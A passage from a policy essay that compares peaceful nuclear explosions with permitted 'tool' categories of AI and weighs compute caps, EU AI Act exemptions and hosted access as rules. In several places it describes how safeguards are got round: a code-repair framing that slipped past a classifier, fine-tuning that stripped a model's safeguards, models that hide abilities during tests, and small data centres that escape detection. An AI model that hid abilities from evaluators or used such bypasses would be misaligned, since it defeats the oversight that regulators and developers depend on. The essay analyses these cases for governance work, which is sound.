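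Both this wording and the phrase "can easily be made to perform" cover what a customer could turn the product into as well as the product as sold, so they are much harder to satisfy than Karnofsky's definition. Aguirre concedes that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that are poor at planning or that avoid questions about what to do. If neither works, hardly any strong general model could count as passive.

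The definitions are also inconsistent. Under the liability rules, weakness depends on the tasks for which a system "is intended", while under the risk tiers, intelligence depends on what the system does best. A developer who sold an expert chemistry model as a homework helper could argue that it was weak under the liability rules, but would have no such argument under the tiers. Aguirre leaves the exact definitions to companies, nonprofits and government agencies, which could fix this fairly easily.

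A more basic difficulty is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but that no one can confidently predict this beforehand, so they limit the amount of computation instead.

### How much computation went into it

Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The leading models of early 2025 took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Shortly before these proposals, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had drafted an international limit, borrowing from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

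Aguirre would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second to run one. Developers would have to report their figures from 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per second. The MIRI draft sets much lower limits:

- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over the code and data for inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors.
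- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden unless the Technical Body grants an exception.
- For models that already existed when the agreement took effect, further training above 10²³ FLOP is forbidden.

Aguirre's ceiling is thus 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, partly because the two limits serve different purposes. Aguirre intends his as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on other rules for systems below it. No known model had reached his cap when he proposed it. MIRI relies mainly on its compute limit, so it set that limit below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

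MIRI's draft also limits hardware. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored group could therefore train a forbidden model only very slowly.

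Computation is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer three years from now could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 27 times as much today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and allows the Technical Body to lower the limits. Aguirre expects his cap to need tightening too.

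Developers could also hide computation by training a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and then reporting only the small model's training. Aguirre's accounting rules prevent this by adding the large model's training to the total. The rules do not count discarded trial models.

Both compute rules are cruder than a capability test because they ignore what a finished model can do. MIRI's draft lets people keep running models from before the agreement, however much computation was used to train them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had released many of them openly, so those models could not be recalled. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They also write that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running,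 governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so anyone adopting the draft now would have to reconsider the exemption for existing models.

### One coding model, two products

Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a general model that writes software as well as a human expert, and sells it in two forms, an assistant and an agent. The assistant is a chat window. A programmer pastes in faulty code, the model explains the fault and suggests a patch, and the programmer decides whether to install it. The agent is the same model, without any retraining, plus software that gives it a task, runs the commands it writes, shows it the results, repeats the process until the patch works, and then installs the patch.

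Under Karnofsky's definition, only the assistant is a tool. But the difference between the two products can be small in practice, because a tired programmer who installs every patch without reading it is still using a tool. A rule based on declared purpose would probably permit both products, since the company can truthfully say that both help programmers.

Neither product is a Scientist AI. The company trained the model to give answers that users like and to solve their problems, so it has goals by Bengio and colleagues' test, even in a chat window. A Scientist AI could still help the programmer by estimating whether a proposed patch was likely to work or cause damage.

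Under Aguirre's tiers, the model is clearly strong in generality and intelligence. Its autonomy is harder to judge, because the assistant cannot act but someone can easily turn it into something that can. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, even though hobbyists had been running it in a loop with AutoGPT since 2023. He must therefore mean that a strongly autonomous model has to be good at long tasks once connected to such software, and this one is. Both products then fall into the tier for systems with all three properties. The company could argue that it controls the chat window and would block attempts to automate it. If regulators accepted this, the assistant would drop to the tier for two properties, which does not require approval before training. But both products use the same model, so the company would still need approval unless it gave up the agent.

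The assistant would also have trouble escaping Aguirre's stricter liability. The model isn't weak or narrow, and it is passive only if adding the extra software counts as more than a "modest modification", which is hard to argue. The model wouldn't qualify for the low-computation exemption either, because the threshold for that exemption can be at most a tenth of the cap, and the model used three times that much.

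The model's training compute is below Aguirre's cap, so the company could train it and report the figure. But it is 300 times MIRI's limit, so neither product could exist unless the company had trained the model before the agreement took effect. In that case, the company could keep running both. Adding the software that makes the agent would not count as training, because it leaves the model's internal numbers unchanged. The company could also train the old model further to make it a better agent, but with at most 10²³ FLOP, one three-thousandth of the original amount. Developing better methods for running agents might count as restricted research.

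| Definition | What it tests | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's description | Declared purpose | Tool | Tool |
| Karnofsky | Who takes the last step | Tool | Agent |
| Bengio and colleagues | Design | Not a Scientist AI | Not a Scientist AI |
| Aguirre, risk tiers | Capability | Strictest licensed tier, or possibly the one below | Strictest licensed tier |
| Aguirre, training cap | Compute | Allowed, with reporting | Allowed, with reporting |
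| Scher and colleagues, new model | Compute | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Scher and colleagues, existing model | Compute and date | May keep running | May keep running |

Aguirre's limit on running speed might separate the two products in an extreme case. Reaching the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take about 100,000 H100 chips. A very large team of agents working together on one task could use that many. An assistant might need as many to serve all its customers, but the customers' conversations are separate, and Aguirre's text does not fully clarify whether regulators should add up the computation they use.

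Only Karnofsky's definition clearly separates the assistant from the agent, because it is about the product rather than the model. Many people would want a rule to make this distinction, since a chat window that suggests patches seems much less dangerous than software that installs them. But a customer who can send the model questions and run its answers can turn the assistant into an agent in an afternoon. Rules about the model avoid that problem but treat the two products alike, so regulators have to either restrict a fairly harmless assistant or allow a powerful agent.

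## Could a banned AI capability be relabelled as a permitted tool?

A company would be relabelling if it built a system that the rules forbid and got it approved by calling it an assistant. A customer who buys a coding assistant and later turns it into an agent has not relabelled anything, because the product was a real assistant when the company sold it.

The nuclear history includes both relabelling and conversion. Brazil's president proposed relabelling in 1967 when he told his ministers not to call an explosive device a bomb. CIRUS is a case of conversion, because it was a genuine research reactor and India later used its plutonium in an explosive. The dispute between India and its two suppliers over "peaceful purposes" was at least partly an honest disagreement, since all three governments knew what India was considering and interpreted the same words differently.

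People who worry about evasion in AI often cite cases that are actually conversions or disagreements. None of the main cases is a proven relabelling by a developer, partly because governments have so far banned very few AI systems and developers have no need to disguise legal ones. But the cases do give some idea of where relabelling would work.

### Declared purpose

India defended its 1974 explosion by saying its purpose was mining and earth moving. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a company's stated purpose has legal effect. The Act bans a short list of practices, places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems and leaves most other software alone. A system's category often depends on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider (usually the developer) intends, judging by its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

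One of the bans has an exception that works much as the peaceful category did. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company could take software that managers use to identify workers who seem resentful and sell it as safety equipment. The European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, anticipated this. In guidance from February 2025, it interpreted the exception narrowly and said it does not cover general monitoring of stress at work.

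High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists eight areas in which a system's purpose can make it high-risk, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas can still escape the duties if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

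- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace a person's assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It has to write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request, but nobody has to approve them in advance.

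Suppose a company sells software that puts job applications into a standard format for recruiters. This is preparatory work, so the exemption probably applies. The next version also gives each applicant a score, and a recruiter with 400 applications opens only the 20 with the highest scores. If the company still described the product as a formatting aid, that would be relabelling. An official who saw only the company's own written assessment might not notice.

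The company would have less room than this suggests. A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, for example by using their personal data to predict how well they will work, and software that scores applicants almost certainly does this. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company also cannot escape the high-risk category by keeping a person in the decision. This is nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's approach, in which a system is a tool because a person takes the last step.

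The company also could not split the scoring software into several harmless-looking modules and exempt each one. According to Cuatrecasas, the exemption does not cover part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, and the Commission applies this to systems of cooperating agents too. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance vendor, adds that a disclaimer against high-risk uses has no effect if the marketing invites them. It also cites Article 25 of the Act, under which a customer that repurposes a general model for a high-risk use becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

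The Commission accepted comments on its draft guidelines until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, so the final wording may differ.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers that exempted themselves should no longer have to register their systems in an EU database. They would still have had to write an assessment, but without a list of these systems, officials would not have known which assessments to ask for. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that the European Parliament and the member governments restored the requirement, though providers can now register less information. The amending law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

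The same law also delayed the duties, until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Until then a provider has no duties to avoid, so the exemption shows only that relabelling is possible. Once the duties apply, the authorities will be able to reclassify a system whose provider made an honest mistake, and to fine a provider that misclassified one to avoid the rules.

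Selling a product also makes it hard to hide what it is for. A company that sells applicant-scoring software has to tell recruiters that it scores applicants, and an inspector can read its marketing too. India didn't have to convince anyone before its test, and very few people knew about the test beforehand. The comparison is less reassuring when a developer builds a powerful system for its own use, because it has no customers and so doesn't need to advertise what the system does.

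The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed solely for scientific research. A developer trying to avoid the law might therefore gain more by calling its system military than by calling it peaceful.

### Supplier terms

Canada supplied the CIRUS reactor and the United States supplied its heavy water in return for India's promise of "peaceful use", a term the suppliers had never defined. Meta was more specific about Llama, a family of language models that people can download and run on their own computers. Its terms forbid military, warfare and espionage uses.

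In November 2024 James Pomfret and Jessie Pang reported for a news agency that Chinese researchers had adapted an early Llama model for military use. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. Their system, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy. Meta could do little more than object, because the researchers had their own copy of the model.

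The researchers described ChatBIT in a published paper and called its purpose military, so this was not relabelling. They had converted a general model into a specialised one and, if the report is right, ignored Meta's terms. Those terms left them almost no room to argue, unlike the wording of India's CIRUS promise, but that made no practical difference once they had the model.

ChatBIT's importance is easy to overstate. The researchers trained it further on about 100,000 military dialogues, which is very little for a language model, and did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Meta called the version of Llama it was built on outdated. By the end of 2024 Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were releasing strong models of their own, so a Chinese military laboratory had less reason to use an American one. India in 1956 had no domestic alternative to a foreign reactor, or at least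 none it could have built as quickly.

Three days after the report, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Meta had a reasonable case for trusting its own government more than China's, but the rule now depended on who the user was as well as what the user did. Trivedi had disliked the same feature in the NPT.

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute with the US Defense Department that looks more like the argument over CIRUS. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of the dispute, says the company had loosened its terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. The Department could not use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

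In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

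Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the results so far conflict. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found that the Department had enough support for its view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

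The Department did not relabel anything either. It openly asked Anthropic to drop the restriction on autonomous weapons, and Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute as a failed negotiation about how the Department could deploy Claude. The case resembles India's in the wording each customer wanted. India claimed the freedom to use nuclear technology "for any peaceful purposes", and the Department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Either phrase lets the user decide most of what it covers.

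Anthropic's narrower terms, unlike the CIRUS promise, forced the customer to object beforehand, when the supplier could still refuse. India had been able to carry out its test first and defend its reading of the promise afterwards. But the terms also did Anthropic serious harm. After the 1974 test, the supplier, Canada, had ended the relationship, whereas in 2026 it was the customer that did so. The Department cut off Anthropic and told its contractors not to use Claude in their work for it. Other AI companies may have concluded that precise restrictions put their business at risk.

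### One model, two products

The peaceful device that Castañeda called a canister was a bomb in a different casing. Anthropic openly sells one model as two products, both released on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. Mowshowitz's independent commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), finds no other difference between them.

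Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the safeguards worked in an earlier version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked what a user asked and what the model produced. If a classifier detected a forbidden subject, a weaker model answered instead. Fable itself still had the dangerous ability, but the customer wasn't supposed to be able to reach it.

The American government in effect tested this arrangement on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first pair of this kind. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards.

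If so, the officials reasoned much as Fisher had in 1966. They treated the public product as equivalent to the restricted one because someone could apparently turn it into the other. Anthropic says the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Attackers and defenders both need to find the flaws first, so an attacker could describe the job as maintenance and get the same help. That would be relabelling, but a customer would be doing it, and only for a single request.

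Anthropic objected that the method had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that a company which had to withdraw a model over one narrow bypass could hardly release any model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its point is serious. It doubts that any developer can currently make safeguards perfect, so a regulator who demands perfection is in effect banning the underlying model.

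The government relaxed the controls after a little over two weeks, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99 per cent of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

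The comparison with Castañeda's canister fails here because an army could have buried that "peaceful" device as a nuclear mine without changing it, while a Fable user who wants what Mythos offers must first defeat the safeguards. Government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the release without finding a universal way around them, though Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one. The company could also fix a weakness within weeks, even after selling the product. The safeguards protect much less against theft, because a thief who copied the model could probably run it without the classifiers.

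Selling one model as two products is therefore not relabelling as long as the safeguards do roughly what the seller claims. It would be relabelling if a developer knew the safeguards didn't work and used them to get a forbidden model approved, but there is no evidence of that here.

Anthropic is more worried about relabelling by users. In its August post, it warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous biological tasks "look like ordinary research pursuits". It gives no particular case, so this too is unproven, but the tactic is plausible because so much honest biology involves dangerous material. Researchers making a live vaccine, for example, have to grow the germ it protects against.

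Anthropic responded by giving little weight to users' stated reasons for asking about biology. Fable 5 at first blocked almost every biological question. In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut diverted requests by about 85 per cent in its tests, but Fable still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. Professional biologists therefore could not use it for much of their work. Unlike the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, a ban on biological ability in AI would deprive many people of a useful product, so Anthropic lets some of them apply for access to Mythos.

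### A drug-discovery program in reverse

CIRUS produced plutonium as part of its normal operation as a research reactor. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues showed that a narrow AI tool can also have a dangerous by-product. Urbina worked for a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. Its software proposed molecules and normally avoided those it predicted would be poisonous. After the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats asked the company how someone might misuse such technology, the researchers made the software favour poisonous molecules as an experiment.

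In less than six hours the program generated about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, and many were new. The researchers wrote that they had worked on drug discovery for years without seriously considering this use.

The researchers had built a genuine medical tool and published the experiment as a warning, so nothing was relabelled. The experiment is a clear case of conversion, or at least of how easy the first step of a conversion can be. It also complicates rules that treat narrow systems as safe. The program could not do general tasks such as writing an essay, it took no action of its own, and it would have fallen into one of the least regulated categories in most proposals for tool AI. If a government banned AI that designs chemical weapons, a company with such a program could truthfully say that it owned only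 a drug-discovery program.

But anyone who wanted to turn the list of molecules into a weapon would still have needed skilled chemists, equipment and ingredients that governments control. The researchers made none of the substances, so the toxicity figures were predictions, and some of the molecules might have been unstable or impossible to make. Chemists had also known how to make VX for decades without AI. A "peaceful" nuclear device was much closer to a bomb, because it already contained the plutonium and its design had been shown to explode.

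### Lines that drift

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and that limit is as strict now as it was then because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. A limit on the computation used to train an AI model becomes less strict over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

The research group Epoch AI compared the abilities of leading models with the computation used to train them. It found that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same level. Scher and colleagues had used an older estimate of three times. If the factor is k, the computation that a developer needs for some ability today is C, and the legal limit is L, the ability falls below the limit after t years, where

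t = ln(C / L) / ln(k)

A coding model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP today exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by a factor of 300 (C / L = 300). A developer could train an equally good model within the limit after 3.2 years if k = 6, or after 5.2 years if k = 3. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general model could pose "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. A developer could train an equally good coding model below that threshold after 1.9 or 3.1 years, respectively. These figures are rough, since nobody knows whether the trend will continue or whether it is the same for every ability.

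Running a model is getting cheaper even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about $0.30 a question for a model to score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science, and less than 18 months later it cost $0.0004 with another model.

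This estimate covers the price of answers, not training, so 13 doesn't belong in the formula above. It is more relevant to limits on hardware, such as the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips. If people can get much more work out of the same chips each year, a group just below that limit can do more each year without breaking any rule. How much more is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly fall in price at only 5- to 10-fold. Part of any fall may also come from companies cutting their profit margins. Roodman and Bye suggest this as one reason why prices fall fastest just after a new level of ability appears, by about 75-fold a year, compared with only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

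A developer that benefits from this drift has not relabelled its model, because it reports the true amount of computation and the model is below the line. Leaving part of the training out of the report would be relabelling, as would splitting one training run into several and reporting each as a separate model. Drift makes such cheating less necessary, since a developer willing to wait can reach the same ability legally.

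Governments could test what finished models can do instead of counting computation, although many models can now recognise a test and might hide an ability during it. Governments can also change the computation threshold. The European Commission has the power to do this under the AI Act, and to apply the Act's extra duties to a model below the threshold. The newest and most capable models, which worry regulators most, will probably keep using far more computation than the older ones that fall below the threshold over time, at least while companies can afford it.

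US export controls on AI chips show how quickly a company can adapt to a measured limit, and how quickly a government can respond. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded set figures for both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower data exchange and almost the same calculating speed. It had changed the chips rather than relabelled them, and the sales were legal. A year later the United States extended the rule to cover the new versions, but by then Chinese companies had bought a large number. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

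## How far does the nuclear case carry over, and what rules would follow?

Nobody appears to have compared peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) with permitted categories of AI in print. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Her review covers the Manhattan Project, deterrence, the IAEA and reactor safety, but not PNEs. The closest work is Mukherjee's 2022 study of how Homi Bhabha gained control of India's nuclear programme. Mukherjee observes that only intent separates a peaceful device from a weapon, but the study's lesson for AI is that one eminent scientist with influence over a prime minister can shape a country's policy. The comparison between PNEs and tool AI is therefore an inference from two separate histories, and specialists have not yet had a chance to criticise it.

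### The argument over nuclear models

Most writers who take nuclear control as a model for AI borrow its institutions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield proposes an agency that would monitor AI developers and spread the benefits of AI. He expects it to grow slowly, as the IAEA did. The IAEA's first safeguards rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues count the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding limits.

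Hatz describes several earlier versions. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes that leading countries regulate their own developers, share the benefits widely, and jointly deny chips to countries that don't take part. Mauricio Baker concluded in 2023 that governments could verify compliance with an AI treaty about as well as they had with nuclear treaties, if they concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. They found that great powers will seriously consider radical ideas for a few years after a shock, but that secrecy and mistrust can defeat those ideas.

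Critics answer that the nuclear model does not suit AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a general-purpose technology differs too much from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments could not stop AI from spreading for long, and that trying to do so would concentrate it in a few hands and make society more fragile. Afina and Lewis rejected an AI equivalent of the IAEA in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023).

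Hatz replies that an analogy doesn't have to match closely to be useful, because it can show people what not to copy. PNEs are mainly useful in this way, as an example of a permitted category that went wrong.

### Where the cases match and where they don't

PNEs are a closer match for AI than nuclear power is, because the same object can serve the permitted use and the forbidden one. Fisher, Myrdal and Castañeda all agreed that there was no line between civil and military nuclear explosives. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military programmes, and AI has nothing like it. The claim about nuclear technology is roughly right for power stations but wrong for explosives.

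Engineers do sometimes find a test that distinguishes things that look alike. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried a different load of warheads. American inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to show that AI lacks a comparable test, because researchers who try to read a model's internal workings cannot yet produce evidence that other experts would all accept.

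The comparison is much weaker when it comes to the benefits a ban would remove. Fisher could reasonably suspect anyone who wanted a nuclear explosive for digging, but a regulator cannot suspect everyone who wants a coding assistant. Honest demand for AI is enormous, so a permitted category would always have defenders, and a dishonest applicant could hide among the many honest ones. The two cases are more alike for superintelligence, whose benefits are about as hypothetical as those of PNEs were in 1968.

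Violations are also harder to detect with AI. A large nuclear explosion registers on seismometers around the world, but training a model produces no such signal, so inspectors have to look for the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a data centre must be to escape detection. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. One with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, software for spotting data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

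How much this matters depends on where governments set the limit. If large clusters work as efficiently as the 16 chips that would need two years to reach the MIRI draft's limit, the times are roughly these:

| H100 chips | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to MIRI's limit (10²⁴) | Time to Aguirre's cap (10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial cooling | 12 days | 32 years |
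| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site | 3 hours | 4 months |

A site that satellites would probably miss could break MIRI's limit in under two weeks but would need decades to reach Aguirre's cap, so the stricter rule is much harder to police. Anyone breaking either rule would still need the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million may be unaccounted for. They warn that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites. But a government that set out to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

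Finding a data centre would not reveal that a model trained there had been mislabelled. A developer can train a forbidden agent in a known data centre and call it an assistant, just as India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on copying. Every plutonium device needs its own core, but anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission needs rare materials, while models spread easily once someone releases their weights (the internal numbers that training produces). After 1974 Canada could still withhold fuel, parts and advice from India, whereas a developer whose weights have leaked has much less to withhold. South Africa could destroy its six bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium, but no company could prove that it had deleted every copy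 of a model.

Companies build most of the leading AI systems, which makes enforcement easier in one way. Canada could not search India's laboratories or fine its scientists, but a government can search and fine a company on its own territory. Anthropic, for example, complied with the American order restricting its models in June 2026. That advantage disappears if a government wants the forbidden system for itself or protects a company that is building one. Other countries would then have roughly as little power to enforce the rules as Canada had in 1974.

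### Name what the rule excludes

India could defend its test because it had promised peaceful use without explicitly ruling out explosive devices. Suppliers later closed this gap. According to SIPRI (2025), they now say their conditions help prevent diversion to "nuclear explosive activities", a phrase that makes no exception for peaceful uses such as digging canals. A similar AI rule would specify what nobody may build or do with a model, whatever the reason. For instance, it might forbid connecting a certain model to software that lets it act without a person's approval.

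The American heavy water contract did not mention plutonium, which shows that terms need to name by-products too. Terms for an AI model should therefore cover altered copies of the model and other models trained on its answers.

Scher and colleagues say that treaties use numerical caps to head off disputes about wording, and cite the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on weapons tests. But an exception can make a cap ineffective. The 1974 limit didn't cover peaceful explosions, so the superpowers needed a second treaty for those.

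A rule based on capability has to be broad, so it also covers harmless systems. The MIRI draft calls its own definition of AI "possibly too broad" and proposes refining it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition. But it also warns against a narrow rule. If a treaty prohibited only machine learning, researchers might race ahead with another method the wording didn't cover. Nor can anyone list every dangerous use in advance, as the drug-discovery researchers found when their program proposed nerve agents.

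The main objection is that honest users lose benefits they had good reason to want, as biologists did when Fable refused their questions. Exceptions can restore some of these benefits, though most would make the rule depend on purpose again. That is tolerable if somebody other than the applicant judges the purpose. India judged its own purpose, and under the EU's AI Act a company still makes the first assessment of whether its system is high-risk. Outside review takes time and money, which would burden small developers most.

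### Provide the service and keep the system

Under Article V, a nuclear power would have brought and fired the device itself, and the customer would have received only the excavation. Hosted access to AI works similarly. Customers send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on the supplier's computers. AI companies already sell hosted access on a huge scale, so this part of the bargain could start at once.

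However, the supplier would keep less control than a nuclear power. Nobody can use a crater to make another explosive, but a customer can use a model's answers to train another model, or attach software that turns an assistant into an agent. Some suppliers also let customers train a hosted model further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to strip safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. That model is long out of date, but the experiment shows that keeping the weights is not enough to control a model. The supplier also has to check the data customers use to train the model and watch for attempts to copy it.

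Dependence is the most serious political objection. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, that 30 of those offer AI chips, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. Many other countries would have to send their data abroad and trust a foreign supplier to keep serving them. India experienced the risk of such dependence when the United States stopped fuelling Tarapur, as did users of Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

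India's old charge of "atomic apartheid" would also return. Under the MIRI draft, only members could operate AI chips in large numbers. Outsiders might still rent computing power or use models remotely, but Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the nuclear regime as a form of structural domination, because countries without weapons have so little say in how it enforces its rules. NPT members still have this argument too. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, writes that peaceful use can unite them as a shared benefit but divides them when it becomes a dispute about rights.

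Gomes would rather let people download models and put the safeguards into the chips that run them. He argues that restrictions push users towards smuggled hardware and unsupervised software. He has good evidence of smuggling, since American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but this is evidence about office rules and a weak guide to what governments would do. His alternative also depends on chip safeguards that are years from wide use, while anyone who downloads a model today can remove its software safeguards in minutes.

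A fairer Article V would give customers rights they could enforce. It would set a date for the service to begin, which the original did not, and an international body could allocate access, as Myrdal wanted for nuclear devices. Suppliers would have to give up the freedom to cut off a customer whenever they liked. Since cutting off customers is also their main way of punishing misuse, they would probably insist on keeping that power for proven violations, and someone would have to decide what counts as proof.

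### Limits and observers

In a 1976 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union kept PNEs for themselves by accepting limits and observers. The most useful part for AI is an attached statement that testing a new explosive was not a peaceful application. An AI treaty could include a similar rule that developing a new kind of system never counts as using a permitted tool. Without that rule, a laboratory could do most of the work on a forbidden system while officially preparing to build a permitted one.

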